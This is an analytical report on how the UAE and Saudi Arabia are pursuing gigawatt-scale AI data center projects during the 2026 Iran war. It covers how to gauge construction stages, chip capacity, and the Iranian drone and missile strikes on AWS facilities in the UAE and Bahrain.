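# How the Gulf states are keeping their AI data center buildout going during the 2026 Iran war

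## The Gulf's data center plans and the war

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are trying to become major centers for artificial intelligence computing. A campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, would draw 5 gigawatts of electricity when complete. Humain, a Saudi state company, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. Both projects predate the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran has since fired on every Gulf state and damaged several data centers. Six months into the war, Bloomberg News reported that the two countries were still going ahead with their plans.

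### Data centers and megawatts

An AI data center is a building or campus of servers with specialized chips. Companies use it to train AI models, which can take tens of thousands of chips running for months, or to run finished models for users. A rack of AI chips draws far more power than a rack of ordinary servers. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove, which is difficult in Abu Dhabi in August.

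Builders give the size of a data center as the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. They use power because the power connection and the cooling plant limit how much computing a site can do, and both are slow and expensive to expand. Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity, and a chip count goes out of date with each new generation. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts, then 1 GW runs half a million chips.

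Companies use the same unit for capacity they have merely announced and for energized capacity, which has a working power supply. Only energized capacity can run a model, and the difference is rarely clear from headlines.

### Who wants them and who is involved

Both governments depend largely on oil and gas and want other sources of growth. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues wrote in the Bloomberg article *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (September 2026) that the two countries have courted AI developers with abundant land and energy. Data centers use that energy to provide services that can be exported by cable, while oil has to leave by pipeline or tanker. The UAE's location also helps, because nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km, close enough for a server there to respond without much delay, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's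 *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

Much of the money comes from sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds that Gulf governments have filled mostly from oil and gas revenue. Saudi Arabia's fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025. The lead company in Abu Dhabi is G42, a state-linked AI group that backs Khazna, the data center developer building the campus. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion in July 2026, during the war, for one of the largest funds ever to specialize in AI deals.

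The American companies involved include hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing (renting out servers over the internet) on a global scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), already had data centers in the UAE and Bahrain when the war began, and Microsoft has been preparing a group of them in Saudi Arabia. Nvidia designs the chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed on to the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus.

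These companies need the Gulf as well. State-backed investors from the region hold significant stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and Fattah and colleagues think this makes it harder for the industry to pull out of the region. It also gives US companies reason to be polite in public whatever they privately plan, so their spending is better evidence of their plans than their statements are.

### What the governments announced in May 2025

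President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, during Trump's tour of the Gulf. The campus would have 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles, with nuclear, solar and gas power. The U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and announced that work was starting on the first 1 GW. G42 would build the campus and run it with several US companies. OpenAI announced that year that the first gigawatt would host Stargate UAE, the first foreign site of its Stargate infrastructure venture, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners.

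The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and promised to tighten the checks on who uses it. The UAE also promised to keep the technology from leaking to anyone else. The restriction on users deliberately leaves Abu Dhabi with few possible replacements if American companies are scared off.

Saudi Arabia's effort began the same month, when the Public Investment Fund created Humain. Humain plans 6 GW of capacity across the kingdom, while the UAE's 5 GW is for a single site.

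### The war so far

The war had one phase of intense fighting that lasted about five and a half weeks. In the long, uneven period since then, the two sides have neither made peace nor returned to full-scale fighting.

The intense phase of the war began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing on Israel, US bases and neighboring states, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026*. By 8 April, ACLED, which keeps a database of armed conflicts, had counted more than 660 events in the Gulf from this retaliation and at least 41 deaths. Iran hit oil fields, ports, airports and homes. The attacks affected every Gulf country, and ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) for April identifies the UAE as the most heavily targeted, with the largest share of successful impacts. In March, drones damaged three AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran also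 attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, closing the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Gulf.

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire. The parties announced it on 7 April, according to Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026), and it began on 8 April. The strikes mostly stopped, but the dispute at sea continued, and a US naval blockade of Iran took effect on 13 April, according to ACLED.

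The US and Iran came closest to a settlement on 17 June, when Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) lists the main terms: a permanent end to military operations, the immediate reopening of the strait, US waivers for Iranian oil sales, and an extendable 60-day period to negotiate a nuclear deal. Eight days later Iran hit a cargo ship leaving the strait along the Omani coast, the US bombed Iranian coastal sites, and Iran fired at US-linked bases in Bahrain and Kuwait.

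Iran and the United States disagreed over what "reopening" meant. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) for July traces the dispute to the memorandum's fifth article, which Iran read as leaving it in charge of traffic and Washington read as a return to free passage. The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026) reports that a US official said on 28 June that both sides would stand down. By 9 July a British minister, Hamish Falconer, was condemning new Iranian attacks on the territory or vessels of Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, in the debate Hansard published as *Iran Conflict* (2026). Satellite images that month showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain that Iran claimed to have hit with missiles. At the end of August, Iran and the United States were not talking, and each was blockading the other at sea.

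Talks have continued on and off since. In late September, negotiators in New York explored a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the US would lift its blockade, sources told The Straits Times (*US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026). An Iranian proposal for a faster agreement failed, and attacks on ships increased again. In October the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, repeatedly hit Riyadh's international airport, killing 12 people in one attack. This is a particular problem for Humain, because an agreement between Washington and Tehran might not stop attacks from Yemen. In November Trump told CNN that new US attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress, as Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. Two weeks later, Iran ordered the strait shut further while Qatar's prime minister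 pressed US officials to restart talks, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026).

As of 7 December, the talks were still stalled, the US was still blockading Iran's ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported continuing exchanges of strikes, well below the intensity of the early weeks, and six incidents involving tankers in three days, including a projectile strike on a ship anchored off the UAE coast.

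Iran's threats have increasingly focused on the data center projects themselves. *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026), from the Associated Press, reports that on the weekend of 10–11 October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened all three in the region if intense fighting broke out again, so cables are not a safe way out of the Gulf. At the end of November, Rezaei told CNN that the targets would include the data centers US companies are still building, and argued that hitting them would set off a financial crisis in the United States worse than that of 1929, according to the i24NEWS report *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). That prediction is far-fetched, but the choice of target is less so, and Iran has already shown that it can hit data centers. Both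 threats were conditional on a return to heavy fighting, so a company building in Abu Dhabi is in effect betting that diplomacy will prevent one.

### What Bloomberg reported

The Bloomberg article appeared on 4 September, a few days into a new round of US and Iranian strikes. (A copy in The Nightly, an Australian newspaper, is headed "The Washington Post", but the text and copyright are Bloomberg's.) The article's main claim is that the Gulf's richest states are pushing ahead even though data centers have been targeted repeatedly. How reliable that claim is depends on who the article's sources were.

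Unnamed people familiar with the matter said state-backed firms had kept working on Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus and had brought in measures to protect workers at the peak of the war. Fattah and colleagues do not say whether work ever paused, or for how long. Khazna said on the record that it was on track to deliver the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had seen no slowdown in customer demand or confidence. Khazna has an obvious interest in saying so, but the public can check whether it meets the delivery date, unlike most of the other statements in the article. The 200 MW is only a fifth of the first gigawatt and 4% of the planned campus.

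The evidence from Saudi Arabia is weaker. Humain says its rollout is on track but gives no number or date. As of 4 September, it planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from domestic and foreign investors, according to unnamed people.

The American companies said very little. OpenAI's spokesperson cited "good progress" on infrastructure and adoption in the UAE but would not elaborate. The statement doesn't commit OpenAI to any amount of capacity, and it came after the company had pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad. The Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, though the article gives no source for this. Microsoft declined to comment but confirmed that its Saudi data centers would open to customers in November. Amazon would not comment beyond its service status page, where it was advising customers to avoid the parts of its network that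 the attacks had disrupted. Around the same time, Amazon announced up to 50 MW of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, a real commitment but less than 1% of what Humain plans. The UAE and Saudi governments did not respond.

Outside investors and advisers were divided. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, found that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were carrying on and others were waiting. One large, unnamed private equity group was looking for Gulf data centers to buy. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who also invests in AI, expected the hyperscalers to spread their investments around the world. He warned that without long-term commitments from them, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers."

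Soliman, an analyst writing for the Middle East Institute, was more confident earlier, in May. He argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran had struck Amazon's sites to create hesitation about the UAE's plans, and that it had failed. Ma and Soliman may both be right, since they are looking at different parts of the question. Nobody in the Bloomberg article doubts that the Gulf governments want to continue, but there is doubt about foreigners. Their hesitation is hard to see from outside, because a company that is quietly delaying a decision has no reason to announce it.

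The article is decent evidence that the Gulf states intend to keep building, but weak evidence that construction is progressing. It has satellite images of damage in Bahrain but none of progress in Abu Dhabi. It gives no figure for capacity already running on the campus or at Humain's sites, names no customer with a signed contract for a given number of megawatts, and reports no completed financing for either project. It is also unclear whether Khazna's "on track" refers to the prewar schedule or a later one.

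Investors, officials and journalists have to judge whether the buildout is really continuing and whether it could go on for as long as the war might. The buildings are the place to start, because outsiders can check whether a hall exists and has power. The next questions are what the strikes did, which sites are exposed, and what it costs to protect one. Data centers also need electricity, so it matters whether the Gulf can still deliver the land and energy it offers in a war that has hit oil and gas facilities. Then there is the question of who pays, and who bears the loss if a missile gets through. Chips and customers come last. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have the least control over these, because Washington decides who may buy the chips and a handful of American companies decide whether to use the halls.

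## How to tell how much has been built

Centix Global AI has signed a framework agreement for a 200 MW campus in Al-Ain, an inland city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (7 December 2026). Khazna's first delivery at the UAE-US AI Campus, due by the end of the same month, is also 200 MW, but it is further along than an agreement, since Khazna already had two buildings partly up a year ago.

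Projects like these are easier to compare by stage: announced, financed, under construction, energized, fitted with chips, and finally rented and in use. Every project needs power and chips before it can operate, but projects don't always go through the stages in order. Developers often sign a tenant before they build anything, because lenders like to see one, and a drone strike can set a working site back several stages.

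### What counts as evidence

An announcement commits a company to very little. Words like "framework", "memorandum" and "up to" usually mean that a project has only been announced, and so does a completion date with no named builder. Adding announcements together can also count the same capacity twice. In November 2025 Humain signed a framework for 500 MW with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a month later it agreed a joint venture for up to 1 GW with center3, part of the Saudi telecoms group stc. It isn't clear whether the two figures include some of the same data halls. Both come from IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), an article from a paid newswire.

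A project is financed when somebody has signed a deal for a stated amount of money. Humain's hope in September of raising $2.5 billion didn't meet that test. Its first deals to meet it were signed in November, when Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, agreed to $667 million of financing, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

A developer invites bids (a tender) and picks a contractor before construction starts, so a tender is good evidence that a company is serious, and also evidence that it has no builder yet. To confirm that work has started, outsiders mostly rely on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone, and that images add an independent check. The research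 group Epoch AI combines images with permit data in a public database of large sites, which it launched with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Satellite images can show cleared land, a steel frame, a roof, and later the cooling plant and the substation, but not whether the racks inside hold any chips.

Getting power takes longer than most announcements imply. In Saudi Arabia a new site needs a feasibility study, a capacity review, a connection point, a bigger substation and a final acceptance test by the grid operator, according to IT Business Net, and the worldwide wait for transformers is two to four years. But the Saudi communications ministry, MCIT, promises investors a full grid connection in less than 27 to 30 months in *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). Substation contracts are therefore a better guide to a company's real timetable than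 its targets. Humain does reasonably well by this measure. Tenders went out in the first half of 2026 for two substations and a grid supply point of 2,000 megavolt-amperes, which could carry at most about 2 GW, roughly what Humain wants to have by 2030.

Chips are the hardest thing for outsiders to verify, because only the people inside the building and the sellers can count them. Outsiders can more easily check whether a site is in use. A named customer can confirm that it is running work there, and when a cloud company opens a new region, anyone with an account can try to rent a server in it. Microsoft has promised to open its Saudi region in November, so outsiders will be able to test that claim even though Microsoft has published no megawatt figure for the region.

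Press releases and headlines tend to make a project sound a stage or two further along than it is, usually without saying anything false. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the partners were breaking ground on 1 GW in Abu Dhabi. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, land clearing began on 9 June, and only for two buildings totaling 200 MW. A year later, TradeArabia published *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but only 4% of the campus was due to open. In October 2026, Humain gained its "first customer" at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast. The deal was a preliminary agreement with Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, for up to 50 MW at a site that won't start operating until late 2027 at the earliest, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

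The same problem occurs within the ministry's catalogue. It puts the kingdom's data center capacity at about 470 MW on one page and "500MW+" on another. It also gives investors a "time to market" of 10 to 24 months, then five pages later gives 27 to 30 months including the full grid connection.

### Khazna's 200 MW

Khazna's deadline is 31 December 2026. By 7 December no report had appeared that it had delivered the 200 MW.

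The target year for opening Stargate UAE has not changed since before the war. In October 2025, the first 20% was on schedule to open in 2026, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). In late October 2026, G42 and its partners were still aiming for that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). This partly clarifies what Khazna means by "on track", since it is still working to the prewar year. But the target specifies only a year, so a delay from spring to December would not show.

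Epoch AI has published the most detailed independent estimate. When it last updated its page on the site, on 23 November 2026, it put the current power at zero and forecast that both buildings would be operating around 1 December, at 100 MW each. This forecast gives Khazna little support, because the newest satellite image behind it dates from 16 November 2025, more than three months before the war began, and so it contains no information about what happened on the site during the war. The image shows two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of any others. Epoch AI estimated their completion date by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which is a sensible way to make a forecast from one image. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman building is now due in December 2026 itself,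 more than a year late.

Newer satellite images have been hard to get, which makes it harder to independently check statements from the companies building the data centers at a time when those statements have become less trustworthy. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported in March that both major US satellite companies, Planet and Vantor, were delaying or blocking images of the Middle East. In April, Planet stopped distributing images of Iran and the Gulf states, citing a US government request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Some images have come out anyway, including those of the damaged Amazon sites in Bahrain in July.

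The two buildings are very likely standing by now. They had a good start, Khazna's state-linked owner has plenty of money, and people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had continued. The buildings could easily open a few months late.

Even an announcement on 30 December would not necessarily show that the servers are installed. Khazna is a developer, so it can truthfully say it has delivered a hall once the power and cooling work, even if G42 and its partners still have to install the servers. The announced capacity could also mean either the power that reaches the servers or the power that the whole site draws. The ratio of the site's power to the servers' power is called power usage effectiveness. New data centers in the UAE are designed for a ratio of about 1.18, according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), another paid newswire article.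 At that ratio, 200 MW of servers needs 236 MW from the grid, and a site that draws 200 MW in total has only about 170 MW for its servers.

The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE is much further behind. Epoch AI's median estimate for completing the full gigawatt is January 2028. In its optimistic case, work on eight more buildings starts in December 2025 and takes a year and a half, as expected for the first two, so the gigawatt is finished in the third quarter of 2027. Nobody has published evidence that work on those eight buildings started. If it began in January 2027 and took as long, the gigawatt would be finished in mid-2028. The remaining 4 GW of the campus is even further behind, because officials are reconsidering where to put it.

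### Saudi Arabia's totals and Humain's targets

Saudi Arabia publishes a national total for data center capacity, but there is no equivalent figure for the UAE's campus. Saudi data centers of all kinds had 68 MW of operational capacity in 2021, 440 MW in 2025 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026). The kingdom has more than 60 data centers, so the average is under 8 MW. Most are presumably ordinary server halls for banks, telecoms companies and government offices, and the total doesn't show how much of the capacity can run AI chips.

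Other counts are lower. S&P Global's *Saudi Arabia data center market* estimates capacity at 222 MW for the first quarter of 2025, about half of what the ministry reported for that year. Capacity could have doubled within months, but it seems more likely that the two figures cover different things, so it is safer to follow one series over time than to compare two.

Humain has much larger targets of 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Saudi Arabia as a whole added about 93 MW a year between 2021 and 2025. If Humain is starting from close to nothing, it would have to add about 475 MW a year to reach its 2030 target, five times the national pace, and then about 1 GW a year until 2034. Past growth gives no reason to expect this, though it is possible because one AI campus can have more capacity than dozens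 of ordinary data centers. The government's own goals for 2030 aren't very consistent. IT Business Net gives the national target as 1.5 GW, less than Humain alone is aiming for, while the ministry's August catalogue lists 3 GW of AI capacity.

In August 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said that the company had broken ground in Riyadh and in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, and expected to open both sites in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). No announcement of either opening is on record. Two full openings would have raised the national total by 200 MW, to about 667 MW. But MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) still gave the first-quarter figure in August 2026, and the ministry's catalogue that month listed only "500MW+". The government advertises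 its growth eagerly, so it would very likely have reported another 200 MW. Humain may have opened a small part of either site, but it very probably did not open both at full size on time.

Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building at Oxagon, part of the Neom development. The first 100 MW should be available in 2028, as part of a 360 MW phase on a campus that may eventually reach 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). This is real progress, but much less than originally planned. In February 2025, DataVolt and Neom signed a deal for a first phase of 1.5 GW to be operating by 2028, fifteen times the capacity now expected that year.

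In October 2026 Humain invited bids for a 100 MW data center at Al-Saad in Riyadh, with an option to expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract at about $1 billion for engineering, equipment and construction, or $10 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, which includes the chips, works out at $38 million per megawatt. So a company that has paid for a building without chips may have spent only about a quarter of what a working AI data center costs.

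Humain's largest project, a 6 GW campus, is also its least advanced. According to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), a contractor has won the infrastructure work on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which means the builder joins while the client is still working out the design, often before the price is fixed. The project has therefore moved beyond an announcement, but it is still far from having 6 GW under construction.

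### The smaller Gulf states, and the projects side by side

Bahrain is the one Gulf state where projects have mostly moved backward, because Iran damaged Amazon data centers there that were already in full commercial use. Qatar and Kuwait entered the war with plans. In December 2025 Qai, a Qatari state-owned AI company, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion venture for AI infrastructure, and in March 2025 Microsoft announced plans to open a cloud region in Kuwait. Both projects count as "announced" until a contract or a photograph shows that they have gone further.

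| Project | Capacity | Rung | Date of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | Under construction, due by end of December 2026 | Sept. and Nov. 2026 | Fattah and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 MW | Announced; no clear sign of building work | Nov. 2025 (image) | Epoch AI |
| UAE-US AI Campus, remainder | 4 GW | Announced | May 2025 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
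| Centix campus, Al-Ain | 200 MW | Announced | Dec. 2026 | MEED |
| Humain, Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Under construction; opening in Q2 2026 unconfirmed | Aug. 2025 | Bloomberg Law |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW | Under construction, due 2028 | Sept. 2026 | MEED |
| Humain, Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | Out to tender | Oct. 2026 | MEED |
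| Humain campus | 6 GW | Announced; contractor advising on infrastructure | Sept. 2026 | MEED |
| Amazon, Saudi AI Zone | Up to 50 MW | Announced for 2028 | Sept. 2026 | Fattah and colleagues |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Not published | In use, with damage and degraded service | Sept. 2026 | Fattah and colleagues |

### How many chips fit in 200 MW

Companies report capacity in megawatts or chips, whichever suits them, so it is useful to be able to convert between the two. Humain's October estimate that an 84 MW expansion would hold about 27,000 chips, reported in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), works out to about 320 chips per megawatt.

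84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip

200,000 kW ÷ 3.1 kW per chip ≈ 64,000 chips

Khazna's 200 MW would hold roughly 64,000 chips at Humain's rate of 27,000 chips for 84 MW. IT Business Net cites an estimate from TrendForce, a market research firm, that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 140 kW, or 1.9 kW per chip. At that rate, 200 MW would hold about 100,000 chips, the number the partners have announced for the site. The difference between the two rates probably has two causes. Humain's chips are a mix of Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, and the newer Vera Rubin, which draws more power per chip. Humain may also have included cooling in its 84 MW, while TrendForce's figure covers only the rack.

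Epoch AI converts chip counts into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, to allow for the differences between chips. It estimates that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would equal 253,000 H100s and the full gigawatt about 2 million. That is about eight times the computing power for five times the electricity, because the later buildings would get better chips. The figures of 64,000, 100,000 and 253,000 for the same two buildings are all reasonable estimates, but the last is in H100 equivalents.

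### War delay and ordinary delay

Large data centers run late in peacetime too. The one in Ajman is more than a year behind a target date that fell before the war, so the war can't be why the developer missed it. American projects also slip. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at its site in Abilene, Texas, even though construction had begun, and the town of Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

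A three-month delay at Khazna would therefore be weak evidence that the war has hurt the project. Better evidence would be a cause that exists only in wartime, such as equipment stuck on the wrong side of the Strait of Hormuz, foreign engineers who have gone home, or a contractor that invokes force majeure, the clause that excuses delays caused by events like war. One such cause is already public. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites two people who told Reuters that the builders are changing the first phase in Abu Dhabi to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not determine how the wider redesign would affect the timetable. The war's effect on Oxagon is harder to judge because its plans shrank at some point between February 2025 and September 2026, a period that includes a year of peace and six months of war.

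The companies' explanations will not establish how much the war has affected construction, because a developer that wants tenants will play down the effect and a contractor that wants extra time or money will play it up.

Khazna's claim to be "on track" will prove false if the site has less than 200 MW of energized capacity on 1 January. It is more likely that the company will open one hall and call it the launch of the first phase, which would lead to a dispute over wording. It would then be useful to ask how many megawatts have grid power, since what date, and whose servers are using them. A new satellite image could answer part of this sooner if it showed an unfinished roof or no substation. A third building would be the main sign of progress on the rest of the gigawatt.

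Humain says it is "on track" but gives no date, so outsiders can only judge that claim against the company's earlier promises. It has probably missed the ones for its Riyadh and Dammam sites. The next signs to watch for are a contract with a builder for Al-Saad and a rise of a hundred megawatts or more in the ministry's total in a single quarter. If a full grid connection takes up to 30 months, Humain has to start the process for all 1,900 MW by the middle of 2028 to meet its 2030 target. Outsiders will therefore be able to see a failure coming two and a half years before the target date.

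## What the strikes did and which sites are at risk

AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). A region is a group of data centers that a cloud company sells as one location. Iranian attacks have since put the whole Bahrain region out of service and made the UAE region unreliable, and AWS cannot recover some of the data its customers kept there.

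### The record of attacks

Nobody has published a full, neutral account of the damage. Iran has a motive to exaggerate, Amazon has said little, usually late, and Gulf governments have played the damage down. For example, Dubai's media office described a fire at the Burj Al Arab hotel as "limited", but Bellingcat (2026) found footage of the fire reaching about 30 meters up the building, spanning roughly eight floors.

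| Date in 2026 | Site | Iran's claim | Amazon's response | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two AWS sites, UAE | Deliberate strike | Confirmed direct hits by drones | Satellite image shows a changed roof at one site |
| 1–2 March | AWS site, Bahrain | Deliberate strike | Confirmed damage from a drone that hit nearby | — |
| 23 March | AWS region, Bahrain | — | Confirmed disruption from drone activity | — |
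| 1 April | Batelco site used by AWS, Bahrain | Hit Amazon | Declined to comment | Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company |
| 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | Hit a data center | Not an Amazon site | Dubai denied it, then confirmed falling debris |
| 18 and 21 July | Batelco site used by AWS, Askar, Bahrain | Hit it twice | Declined to comment | Satellite images show damage, extent unclear |
| 24 July, perhaps also 22 July | AWS site, Zallaq, Bahrain | Destroyed it | Declined to comment | Satellite images show damage, extent unclear |

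The March strikes are the best documented. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, "objects" struck one of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region and started a fire, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, according to The Stack. It then confirmed that drones had hit two UAE facilities directly and that another had damaged a Bahrain facility by landing nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates all three strikes to 1 March, but AWS reported the Bahrain zone offline on 2 March.

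Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was deliberate, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The damage doesn't show whether that is true, because a drone that lands near a data center may have missed it or been aimed at something else. Outside verification was also limited. *Ground Truth* (2026), a blog post by the satellite analysis company SynMax, compared images from 1 and 2 March and found a changed roof at one AWS site in the UAE, but no change at the other data centers it examined there or in Bahrain. Images with a resolution of 3 meters don't show small holes or a flooded server hall under an intact roof.

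On 23 March, Amazon confirmed that drone activity had again disrupted AWS's Bahrain region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, Reuters). Amazon did not confirm whether a drone had hit a building.

The evidence for the April strike is less direct. On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. One person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the newspaper placed the strike at the headquarters of Batelco, the Bahraini telecoms company that manages AWS systems there. Amazon declined to comment. But the newspaper's source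 was very probably right, because a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the entire region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed the Bahrain strike on 2 April, along with one on an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's media office called the Oracle report fake news. A day later, the office confirmed that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

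Sources differ on the dates of the July attacks, but three attacks are well supported and a fourth is plausible. ACLED recorded strikes on a Batelco data center at Askar on 18 and 21 July and on Amazon's own site at Zallaq on 24 July, according to ICT Business. METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Wed 22nd July 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of security incidents, adds an attack on Zallaq on 22 July, for which the only evidence of damage is the IRGC's claim. By about 10 a.m. Bahrain time that day, W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) was reporting an IRGC claim to have "attacked and destroyed" the core of an Amazon data center. The claim may refer to Askar the day before or to Zallaq early that morning. According to METIS's entry for 24 July, the IRGC claimed that day to have destroyed "the remnants" of Zallaq, which suggests that it believed it had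 already hit the site.

The type of weapon is also uncertain. Iranian state media claimed cruise missiles, but METIS could not identify the projectiles and labels them drones by default. Bloomberg News checked the damage with images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Bloomberg analyst Adam Farrar found damage at both sites, in places that matched the sharper pictures Iran had released, but could not tell how bad it was. Sentinel-2 pixels are at best 10 meters across, so a destroyed cooling unit could take up less than one pixel.

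No customer seems to have noticed the July strikes, because the Bahrain region had already been down for more than three months, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) points out. Iran was willing to use weapons on data centers that were already out of action, so a company that rebuilds in Bahrain can't assume Iran will no longer target the site.

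### Why the backup design failed

Cloud companies plan for buildings to fail. AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and network links, and careful customers run their software and keep a copy of their data in at least two of them. If a fire closes one zone, traffic moves to the others. The zones have to be fairly close together because software often has to wait until a change, such as a payment, is saved in a second zone, and the wait grows with distance. Amazon keeps the zones of a region within about 100 km of each other. A fire or local flood should affect only one zone, but all the zones are within range of the same drones.

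The UAE region failed in several steps. After the first drone hit, the fire department cut power to the building and its backup generators. Firefighting then caused water damage. The second hit left only one of the region's three zones working, and one zone is unlikely to have enough spare machines to take over the work of the other two.

Services that depend on several zones at once also failed. Many cloud databases keep a copy of the data in each of three zones and accept a change only after at least two copies have recorded it. With two zones down, such a database has to stop accepting changes even though the third copy is undamaged. AWS has not published a detailed account of what happened inside its systems, but the outages are consistent with this explanation. Early on, AWS listed 25 interrupted services and 34 others with problems, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers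 directly hit by drones*. Gizmodo reported that the disruption also affected the management console and the command-line tool, which customers use to control their servers, so customers had trouble with the tools they needed to move elsewhere.

The last safeguard was a copy in another region, which AWS customers have to arrange themselves, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). For a company in Dubai, the obvious nearby choice was Bahrain, but Iran damaged that region within about a day.

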